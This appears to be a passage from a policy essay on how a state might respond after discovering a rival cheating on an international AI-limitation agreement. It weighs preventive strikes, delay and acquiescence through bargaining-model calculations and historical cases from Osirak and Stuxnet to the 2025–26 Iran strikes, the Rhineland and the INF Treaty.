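Taiwan also supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. In bargaining terms, the island resembles the mountain pass discussed earlier, because whoever controlled its chip plants in working order would immediately gain a large advantage. An AI lead too small to threaten American cities might be large enough to win the island, and the winner could then use the plants to build more AI and widen its lead.

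Economic leverage might work in a similar way without any fighting. Fearon's chapter measures power mainly by the ability to conquer territory or coerce a state over its vital interests. His 1995 article's view of power was broader, since its Kuwait example involved leverage through oil. A cheater whose AI other countries depended on might have comparable leverage. The state that discovered the cheating could not easily counter that leverage with a nuclear threat, because few people would believe it would risk its cities over terms of trade.

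But the finder should be less willing to fight a preventive war when the stakes are lower. Suppose a stake is worth 10 in total, with *d* = 0.9 as before, and the finder's chance of holding it will fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The finder would lose 2 in a conventional war and another 100 if the war turned nuclear. It then attacks only if the chance of the war turning nuclear is below 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, fighting now is worth 1 to the finder, no more than the worst possible peace. AI could therefore shift power most easily over low stakes, where a preventive war is hardest to justify.

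### What would have to be true for an attack

Burdette and Demelash ask what makes a preventive attack likely. Clark quotes their framework of four variables, which correspond fairly closely to parts of the bargaining model.

| Variable | Place in the bargaining model | Likely effect of discovering a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the expected power shift | The fall in the finder's chance of winning, and how soon it comes | A large hidden programme suggests a larger shift |
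| Effectiveness of preventive action | The chance that force ends the programme for good | Possible hidden sites make success less likely |
| Cost of preventive action | The finder's losses from war | Nuclear retaliation still keeps them high |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | The terms the finder expects once the cheater is stronger | Years of deception make harsh terms seem more likely |

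In this framework, conflict includes excessive demands by a stronger rival as well as war. This variable can change little in the basic bargaining model, which assumes that the cheater will demand everything it can get. A state that discovered the cheating but expected some restraint from the cheater would value peace more.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of the study, argues that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state's advantage will last. Even then, leaders would have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

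This helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of war to be low. A leader would have to believe all of the following:

- AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably.
- The shift will leave the country at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying it.
- Force can prevent this.
- The fighting will stay limited.

If a leader had an even chance of holding each of the four beliefs, independently of the others, the chance of holding all four would be about 6 per cent. But the beliefs are unlikely to be independent. An adviser who expects a hostile superintelligence might also exaggerate the prospects of a quick strike, which would make the combination more likely than 6 per cent.

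Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect restraint in a race. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks or strikes might fail to eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

An agreement would weaken two of these reasons. Two governments that had signed a treaty to limit AI would presumably believe that AI's dangers were real, and the treaty would have made ordinary-looking computer work a recognised threat. An attack may therefore be more likely after a discovered breach than studies of an open race suggest. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage,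 especially if the rival's leading AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### What leaders believe about AI

Even if Fearon is right about AGI, the state that discovers the cheating could still attack, because its decision depends on what its leaders expect. In his chapter, Mueller writes that war would occur only if AI gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI than in others, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

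The finder need not be confident in this belief to attack. Suppose it has a 0.5 chance of winning a war and will keep that chance if Fearon is right. If he is wrong, the cheater will gain a strategic monopoly within a year and can then ignore the finder's threats. If war costs 0.2 a year, the finder attacks when it thinks the monopoly is more than about 26 per cent likely, so its leaders could go to war even if they think Fearon is probably right.

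That result depends on the losses from war being fairly small, even though the cheater's nuclear weapons still work on the day the finder attacks. If those losses are 0.4 a year, no forecast about AI can justify an attack at these odds, for the reason given earlier. To choose war, the finder's leaders would have to doubt that their own deterrent will work next year, yet expect to get past the cheater's deterrent now.

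Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if neither side plans a preventive war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three *Triple Risk* authors, describes how AI might make it easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. Nuclear powers would then have to assume that they were more likely to lose their forces in a surprise attack. They might move closer to hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. A state that discovered cheating, but knew only that the cheater had trained a powerful model, might have no evidence that the model could find submarines and no way to rule it out.

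Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, at least when its rival is already insecure. He doubts that the American government could do this very effectively, since companies have strong incentives to promise investors dramatic results. Clark sees a similar dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become might make an attack more likely, but keeping leaders ignorant is also unattractive. The leaders of a country that discovered cheating would probably hear the most alarming estimates just after the discovery, when they had the least time to check them.

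Leaders may also expect less from AGI than its developers do. Mueller suggests that China might be content to reach AGI second, copying what it could from the United States and relying on being better at applying the technology. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could effectively control an AGI built by a private company. A state with such views that discovered cheating would expect a much smaller shift in power from the same evidence.

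In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in the volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes before AGI arrives, rather than with its arrival as is commonly assumed, because states do not yet know what their rivals can do or what would provoke them. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, states could also use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a sanction or a blockade, which could prevent some misunderstandings.

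Brundage takes nearly the opposite view of speed, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that rapid change will itself produce international crises. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to his timetable than to hers. If her diagnosis is correct, a shorter ambiguous period should be good news, provided states can see what their rivals are achieving.

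That condition is demanding. Kreps assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published evaluations, computing use and similar signs. She acknowledges that a state may suffer if it opens itself to scrutiny and its rival does not. A secret programme under an AI agreement creates this imbalance. The state that discovers the cheating has disclosed its own work but knows little about the cheater's, so it is most uncertain when it has to judge how far power has shifted.

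## Preventive force: what an attack would gain and cost

Despite these doubts, the finder's leaders may decide that the cheater's programme is about to shift power sharply against them. They would then need a way to stop it by force. The bargaining model assumes that war settles the rivalry for good, but the finder cannot expect such a victory over a cheater whose missiles would survive an attack.

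A limited attack is more realistic. The finder would destroy or disable the sites that the secret programme depends on, leaving the cheater's government and armed forces in place. If the attack worked, it would only delay the programme, because the cheater could rebuild it. The value of the attack would depend on how long the delay lasted and what the finder did with it.

### What a delay is worth

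Suppose the finder's chance of winning a war is 0.5 and will drop immediately to 0.2 if it does nothing, so that it would lose 0.3 of the stake every year. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the finder's chance of winning at 0.5 for this year and the next. With *d* = 0.9, those two years count as 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the average gain is 0.6 × 0.3 × 1.9, or about 0.34 of a year's stake.

The attack might also escalate into a war that costs the finder ten years' stake. In that case it loses its point once the chance of escalation passes about 3.4 per cent, before any other cost. A longer delay would justify a larger risk:

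| Length of the delay | Average gain, in years' stake | Chance of escalation that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18 | 1.8% |
| 2 years | 0.34 | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| Permanent | 1.8 | 18% |

If escalation meant a nuclear war and the loss of a hundred years' stake, each of these limits would be a tenth as high. The limit for a two-year delay would then be about one chance in 300.

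The finder gains much more from an attack if it can use the delay to improve its position permanently. In the earlier example of a twelve-month lead, the cheater had reached level 4 when the finder, still at level 1, caught it. If an attack froze the cheater at level 4 for a year, the finder could double its capability twice and reach level 4 too. If its chance then stayed at 0.5 permanently, the attack would be worth 1.8 instead of 0.34. But the finder would have to do the forbidden work itself and accept its dangers. If it kept to the terms during that year, it would then face the same cheater, still ahead and probably more hostile.

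An attack can also make later years worse for the finder. Suppose the cheater responds by putting more money and people into its programme, whether or not the attack worked, so that from the third year onwards the finder's chance is 0.15 instead of 0.2. Those years have a combined weight of 8.1, so the finder loses 0.05 × 8.1, or about 0.41, which is more than the attack gained.

Bas and Coe reach a related result in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. They find that policies meant to prevent proliferation by delaying nuclear programmes may instead encourage it. One possible reason is that a state confident of delaying its rival's programme has less incentive to offer concessions for ending it.

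### What an attack removes and what it leaves

An attack on an AI programme can destroy buildings, chips and power supplies. These are expensive to replace, and a country that cannot make advanced chips may struggle to replace those at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* gives a recent example. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company. The centres housed three supercomputers built with American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

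Data survive an attack more easily. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of these sites, but most of its customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

Copies of the cheater's models, its researchers' knowledge and any sites the finder had not discovered would also survive an attack. An attack would therefore mainly reduce the remaining shift in power, by depriving the cheater of the chips it needed for further training.

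An attack might also reverse part of the completed shift. Models need chips to run, so a cheater that still had a copy of its model but few chips could not put millions of AI agents to work. But a large country has many ordinary data centres that it could use instead. Destroying all of them would be an attack on its whole economy, and the cheater would be unlikely to treat that as a limited strike.

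### Iraq, Syria and Stuxnet

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In 1981, Israel bombed and wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it.

Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Its defenders argue that Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons. After losing the reactor, Iraq put far more resources into a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and then dismantled it.

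Syria is a better case for preventive force. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria did not retaliate, and no public evidence shows that it tried to build another. Israel did not officially admit the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's leaders not to respond. But Syria seems to have depended on a single unfinished reactor and on foreign help. An AI programme that had already trained useful models would be much harder to stop with one raid.

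By most accounts, Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, broke about a thousand of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. Analysts generally attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich much more uranium than before, but the sabotage did not start a war.

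*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines what makes a state consider such an attack in the first place. It covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the target country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

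If the United States caught China cheating on an AI agreement, all three conditions would hold, since the two countries fought each other in Korea. But the targets in the study had no nuclear weapons to respond with. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), the United States considered attacking both China and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but it attacked neither.

### Iran after a formal finding of breach

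Iran's case resembles the finder's more closely, because an international body had formally established a breach before the attack. Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying. It cited Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

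Israel attacked the next day, and on June 22 the United States struck three nuclear facilities. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between the United States and Iran.

The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time, as Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching uranium because of this damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

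American officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recalls three estimates from the first two weeks: a few months in a leaked intelligence assessment, one to two years from a Pentagon spokesman, and decades from President Trump. A year later, an Israeli analyst estimated the setback at three to five years in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026).

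American intelligence agencies also estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. News organisations report these estimates differently, although they all draw on one Reuters report. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) puts the time needed at three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and nine to twelve months after them. Iran Watch's summary, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026), gives nine months before and a year after. The strikes added about six months in the first version and only three in the second.

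Estimates of a few months and of several years can both be right, because rebuilding a nuclear industry takes much longer than making one bomb from uranium that is already highly enriched. When the strikes began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors have been unable to account for it since. Oleksandr Bulin, summarising the Reuters report for a Ukrainian news site, writes that the unchanged timeline suggests disrupting the programme requires removing or destroying this stockpile.

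The cheater's models would pose a similar problem. The state that found the cheating could get very different estimates of how long an attack would delay the cheater in training a better model and in using the one it already had. Inspectors can at least weigh uranium and carry it away, which they can't do with a model.

The American estimate had not changed after two months of fighting in the 2026 war. This is only weak evidence that bombing cannot delay a nuclear programme, because the attacks mainly targeted Iran's conventional forces. Slattery and colleagues report that Israel did hit some nuclear targets.

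### Whether Iran sped up, dug deeper or stopped

There is no public proof that Iran has rushed to build a bomb. In May 2026, American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need about a year to build one if it decided to, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

The evidence that Iran has gone deeper underground is stronger, but the move began before the bombing. In 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, damaged a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, Iran then began building a replacement inside nearby Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS compared satellite images from June and September 2025 and concluded that construction had sped up after the American strikes.

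Analysts at another research group disagreed. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) found that the work was in its late stages and was neither expanding nor accelerating, and found no sign that Iran could quickly rebuild what it had lost. CSIS's later *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* found more building at the site in 2026. So the earlier sabotage probably sent the work underground, and the bombing may have sped it up.

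Croucher writes that the United States and Israel believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the 2025 strikes, but CSIS has not been able to confirm or refute this from six years of satellite images. Neither campaign hit the site. In November 2026, Trump said that American forces "might have to go after" it, according to Cook's *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (2026).

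Repeated attacks are likely to become less effective as the target adapts. Suppose the finder in the worked example attacks once, accepting a 3 per cent chance of escalation because the limit is 3.4 per cent. Two years later the cheater has rebuilt in better-protected places, and a second attack has only a 40 per cent chance of success. That lowers the limit to about 2.3 per cent, so a 3 per cent risk is no longer worth taking. CSIS calls continuous bombing of Iran's nuclear sites unsustainable and argues for a diplomatic settlement that inspectors can verify.

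### What the attackers lost

One drawback of the strikes was a loss of knowledge about Iran's nuclear program. The day before the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the attack that day made the visit impossible. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

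The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November, after another resolution by the agency's board. Murphy reports that, a year later, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter.

Some of this ignorance predates the strikes. Iran had kept inspectors out of its workshops since February 2021, so the agency already lacked a full count of Iran's centrifuges. But until June 2025 the agency could verify most of the enriched uranium.

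An attack on the cheater would probably also end any inspections under the AI agreement. The finder would then have to judge the damage from a distance, and even allies may judge it differently. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that American and Israeli intelligence assessments diverged after the June 2025 strikes, leaving it unclear whether more strikes would be needed. If the finder cannot tell whether its attack worked, it will not know how long it has to catch up or whether to attack again.

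The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how much other harm an attack can lead to. It has killed thousands of people and disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz (Hürriyet Daily News, *US says Iran talks to continue, 'both sides' pausing strikes*). The two sides exchanged further strikes despite an April ceasefire and an interim deal. In July, American intelligence analysts judged that these strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026). By late August, the war was draining American military stocks and the nuclear question remained unresolved (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026).

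These are the costs of a war with wider aims than a limited attack on a nuclear programme. Trump also aimed to destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities in 2026, as Sullivan (2026) notes in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*. But the limited campaign of June 2025 left the dispute unresolved, and a much larger war followed eight months later. Unlike Iran in that war, the cheater has nuclear weapons.

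A state that attacks after discovering cheating may also lose support abroad. RAND's *Striking First* notes that international law usually forbids preventive attacks, though it accepts truly preemptive ones as self-defence. The study adds that the political damage is greatest when other states do not see the threat as dire. In October 1973, Israel decided against a preemptive strike on Egypt because it expected this damage to outweigh a considerable military advantage.

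Proof of a breach might persuade other states that the threat is real, but it does not make an attack lawful. The day after the IAEA's board declared Iran non-compliant, the agency's head responded to Israel's attack by citing resolutions under which armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. He repeated that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances.

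### Data centres as targets in war

The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. They were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Within days Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Data centres are difficult to defend because they are large, immobile and hard to hide.

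Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands, yet Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, so a strike on a nuclear power's data centres does not automatically lead to nuclear war. This is some evidence that the chance of escalation is low, but the circumstances were very different from those of a preventive attack on the cheater.

Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so the strikes extended an existing campaign to new targets. The finder's attack would end the peace between two nuclear powers. Ukraine was also retaliating, which did not require destroying any particular computer. A preventive attack succeeds only if it hits the sites that matter, which the cheater has tried to hide.

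The cheater would also have far more at stake than Russia did. By one Russian university's estimate, Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, so losing a few supercomputers hardly affected its competitive position. The cheater may believe that its future security depends on the programme under attack. It might also expect the attacks to continue until it gave up.

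The finder's own data centres would also be exposed to retaliation. Iran's drones hit facilities that an American company ran in neighbouring countries, and in October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. In the worked example, if the finder expects to lose a tenth of a year's stake to such retaliation, a 2.4 per cent chance of escalation is enough to cancel the gain from attacking, down from 3.4 per cent.

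### How a target can avert an attack

In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for discouraging preventive attacks on AI: protection, retaliation and reassurance. He is writing about an open race between the United States and China, but a state cheating on AI limits could use them too. Each would affect a different part of the other state's decision about whether to attack after discovering the cheating.

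Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed by intercepting it, concealing or hardening the target's sites, or spreading the work so that no single loss would stop it. If protection halved the attack's 60 per cent chance of success, the finder's average gain would fall from 0.34 to 0.17. Most of these measures cost money in advance and may slow the target's research. They may also achieve little if they leave one weak point, because the attacker can choose where to strike. For Mueller, protection also includes attacking the enemy's forces before they can be used, but between the United States and China such attacks could themselves start a major war.

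Mueller also points out that protection deters only if the attacker would lose something by attacking. Suppose the finder would lose only a hundredth of a year's stake by launching a cyberattack, with no risk of escalation. Even with a 5 per cent chance of success, the finder would gain nearly 0.03 on average, so the attack would be worth trying.

The threat of retaliation makes an attack less attractive. Mueller doubts that threatening to destroy the attacker's AI sector in return would be enough, because a finder that is losing the race might willingly give up its own programme to end its rival's lead. The cheater would therefore have to threaten something worse and make the threat believable. A nuclear threat may well deter a large bombardment, but few would believe it in response to minor sabotage. Neither state can be sure where the threshold between the two lies, and if the cheater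 announced one, the finder could safely do anything just short of it.

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. A state might hope to hide a cyberattack or sabotage, though Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. If the finder had already accused the cheater in public, it would be the obvious suspect, so a finder planning sabotage has another reason to keep its discovery secret.

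The cheater can make peace more attractive by reassuring the finder. The cheater might share technology, open its work to outside scrutiny, or even leave its AI infrastructure exposed to attack as a guarantee of good behaviour, an idea Mueller takes from Hendrycks and colleagues. If the cheater could convince the finder that the finder's chance of winning would fall only to 0.4 instead of 0.2, the gain from attacking would shrink from 0.34 to 0.11.

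A state caught cheating would find it hard to regain trust. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words. He expects rewards to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A cheater might therefore do better to offer the state that caught it regular access to its AI for civilian use than to make a single large concession, since that state would lose the access if it attacked.

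The strategies can also interfere with each other. A state cannot make its data centres both as safe and as exposed as possible, and openness about its work may help an attacker find targets. Mueller therefore favours measures with few side effects, such as the ability to identify attackers and to recover from damage. Under an AI agreement, however, a cheater that keeps many spare copies of its model so that it can recover will find it harder to prove later that it has destroyed them all.

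## Acquiescence: what states have done after discovering secret arms programmes

Iran is unusual. In most of the best-known cases, a government that caught a rival secretly breaking an arms agreement did not attack, even when it had the forces to do so, though it did not necessarily acquiesce either.

A state acquiesces to a secret arms programme if it lives with the cheater's gain and has no plan to remove it. Just after the discovery, this looks much like delay, because in both cases the state protests but does not attack. A state is delaying if it expects to be stronger in a few years and is working to make that happen. It is accommodating if it gives the cheater something in return for a limit on the programme. It may also arm quietly, building forces that offset the gain without saying why. Governments often do several of these at once, and a delay can turn into acquiescence if the plan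 behind it fails.

Appeasement overlaps with all of these. Ripsman and Levy's *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) defines it as a policy of sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war, at least in the short term. A state may appease to settle a rival's grievances, to calm a lesser threat while it deals with a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. Concessions meant to settle grievances are closest to acquiescence, because the appeasing state does not intend to reverse them.

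### Germany, 1933–36

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, banned a German air force and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. Germany evaded these limits for years, and its former enemies gradually found out. *Evading the Treaty*, a newspaper report from 1933, describes a secret finding by Allied inspectors that in 1927 Germany was still far from disarmed, had hidden weapons and was using chemical factories to get around the treaty. A senator who had a copy of the inspectors' report, but would not say how he got it, said the French foreign minister had thrown the report into the wastepaper basket.

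In August 1933 Britain and France were examining new evidence of German rearmament, according to the press report *German Movement*. In 1934 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that German munitions factories had been working almost as if at war for at least a year, and that much of this work broke the treaties (Hansard, 1934). In March 1935 Hitler stopped hiding rearmament and introduced conscription.

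The simplest response would have been for Britain to rearm too. *Britain and the Coming of War* quotes a later speech in which Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, explained with what he called "appalling frankness" why he had not asked voters for this in 1933. He said pacifist feeling was so strong that the country would not have rallied to the cry that Germany was rearming. Britain did begin to expand its air force in 1934. In 1935 it signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own. This was accommodation, since Britain accepted a breach of Versailles in return for a new limit.

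On March 7, 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland. According to New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016), the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures". France wanted to push the troops back across the Rhine, but only with British support, which Britain refused.

*British-French appeasement* reprints part of a memorandum that Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, wrote the next day. Eden described the commitment problem almost exactly. He expected Hitler to repudiate any treaty, even one freely negotiated, once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough. Yet he concluded that Britain should seek a lasting settlement while Hitler was still in the mood for one. He wanted to discourage French military action, resist an economic boycott and offer France something in return for its "acquiescence".

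Eden also regretted losing a bargaining chip, because Britain had been thinking of conceding the Rhineland in talks with Germany. France, however, lost a buffer zone on its own border through the breach.

Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders also believed power had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936, but expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. In the bargaining model, suppose Britain's chance of winning was 0.4 and would rise to 0.5. The left side of the condition for war is then 0.4 − 0.45, or −0.05, far below the threshold of 0.12, so Britain has no reason to fight before it recovers.

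Invented figures can illustrate France's position in the same way. With British help, its chance of winning might have been 0.6 and falling to 0.4, which gives 0.24 and favours war. Alone, its chance might have been 0.35 and its losses 0.4 a year, which gives war a negative value. On these figures, Britain's refusal was enough to rule out war for France.

Britain may not have been only buying time. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, finds that until the last months before the war British strategy was essentially to stay out of continental Europe. The army did not accept a major role there until 1939. A stronger air force could better protect Britain from bombing but not restore France's buffer zone. Gibbs also finds that the Chiefs of Staff substantially supported appeasement and that neither Baldwin nor his successor, Neville Chamberlain, imposed it on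 an unwilling country.

On balance, Britain delayed, but its plan covered only part of the problem. France acquiesced in the loss of the Rhineland but began a large rearmament programme later that year.

### Whether force would have worked in 1936

Churchill later called the Second World War "The Unnecessary War" and said that no war had been easier to stop. Many people have since treated the Rhineland as the lost chance to stop Hitler easily. The political scientist Scott Silverstone disputes this in a New America article. He writes that no one of stature in Britain, not even Churchill, called for backing France in a preventive war.

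A rough calculation shows how much hindsight strengthens the case for force. Suppose a limited war in 1936 would have done 10 units of harm and a later great war 100. Someone who knows that the great war came will favour force if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of preventing that war. Leaders in 1936 who thought a great war only 30 per cent likely would have needed that chance to be more than 33 per cent.

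British leaders also feared that using force would cause the war they wanted to avoid. Scott A. Silverstone says this fear is very clear in the documents (Carnegie Council interview, *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, 2019). Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that an attack would cause a great war that would not otherwise have happened. That adds 14 to the expected harm of attacking (0.7 × 0.2 × 100), so force would have needed an 80 per cent chance of success.

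The prospects for preventive war were probably not that good. Pushing a small German force back over the Rhine would have left Germany with its factories, population and government. Levy reports Silverstone's argument that British and French leaders expected even a successful preventive war to reduce domestic support for fighting and produce an unstable peace that few would see as legitimate. They may also have thought Germany stronger than it was. According to a HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Joseph Maiolo, poor intelligence led Hitler's opponents to overestimate his forces.

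The decision may still have been wrong. A humiliating retreat might have weakened Hitler at home, and the war that followed was so destructive that even a modest chance of preventing it would have been very valuable. But leaders in 1936 could not know that war was coming, and a state that discovers cheating on AI limits will not know what will follow either.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a secret programme, much of it inside a civilian agency called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected this but had little idea of the programme's size until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992 and said the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

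The Soviet programme had run for well over a decade by the time it was discovered. Attacking a nuclear superpower was out of the question, and the United States did not want to rebuild the germ weapons it had given up. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990. They kept the matter quiet, partly because they needed his cooperation on German unification and arms reductions. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then began what Roberts describes as a trilateral process meant to bring Russia into full compliance. The visits to each other's sites ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

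This is the closest historical match to an irreversible gain from AI cheating. Scientists kept their knowledge, and a few vials in a freezer could restart production, much as a copied file could restore a deleted model. No inspector could have shown that every vial was gone. Britain and the United States worked to end the programme, but in practice they acquiesced in whatever Russia kept.

They could accept this because they expected to lose little more. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and germ weapons added little to the damage its nuclear forces could already do. Neither would be true of a growing state whose secret AI programme was still improving.

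### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar inland could help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

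Americans were already arguing about how much Soviet violations mattered. A folder in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) contains an article by Senator Malcolm Wallop that the national security adviser sent to President Reagan that October. Wallop complained that politicians quibbled over whether an activity broke a treaty when they should have asked how it affected the military balance. He thought democracies let violations pass because leaders had staked their reputations on the agreements, because anyone who announced a breach would have to propose an expensive remedy, and because it never seemed a good time to risk the next round of negotiations.

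The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, kept up the pressure for six years and refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the matter was settled. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the radar. In *No Losers*, Perkovich counts this as a violation that the Soviet Union corrected.

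This is a partial exception to Roberts's finding that violators seldom return to compliance without a change of regime. The regime that had built the radar was still in power, but its policy had changed greatly under Gorbachev. The remedy was also unusually easy to check, since satellite images can show whether a stadium-sized building is still standing. The radar was unfinished when the Americans found it, and it would have been of little use in a nationwide defence without a large force of interceptor missiles.

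The second breach was of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and began to deploy the missile. The United States tried talks and sanctions, funded research on a missile of its own, and left the treaty in August 2019. It tested a ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks later.

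This response was reciprocal matching, and it came five years after the accusation. The delay did little harm because American ships and aircraft could already carry missiles of similar range, as the treaty allowed. Roberts notes that during the Cold War it became important to distinguish militarily significant cheating from breaches that cast doubt on Soviet honesty without changing American security. The 9M729 was closer to the second kind, at least for the United States, though it worried European states within its range.

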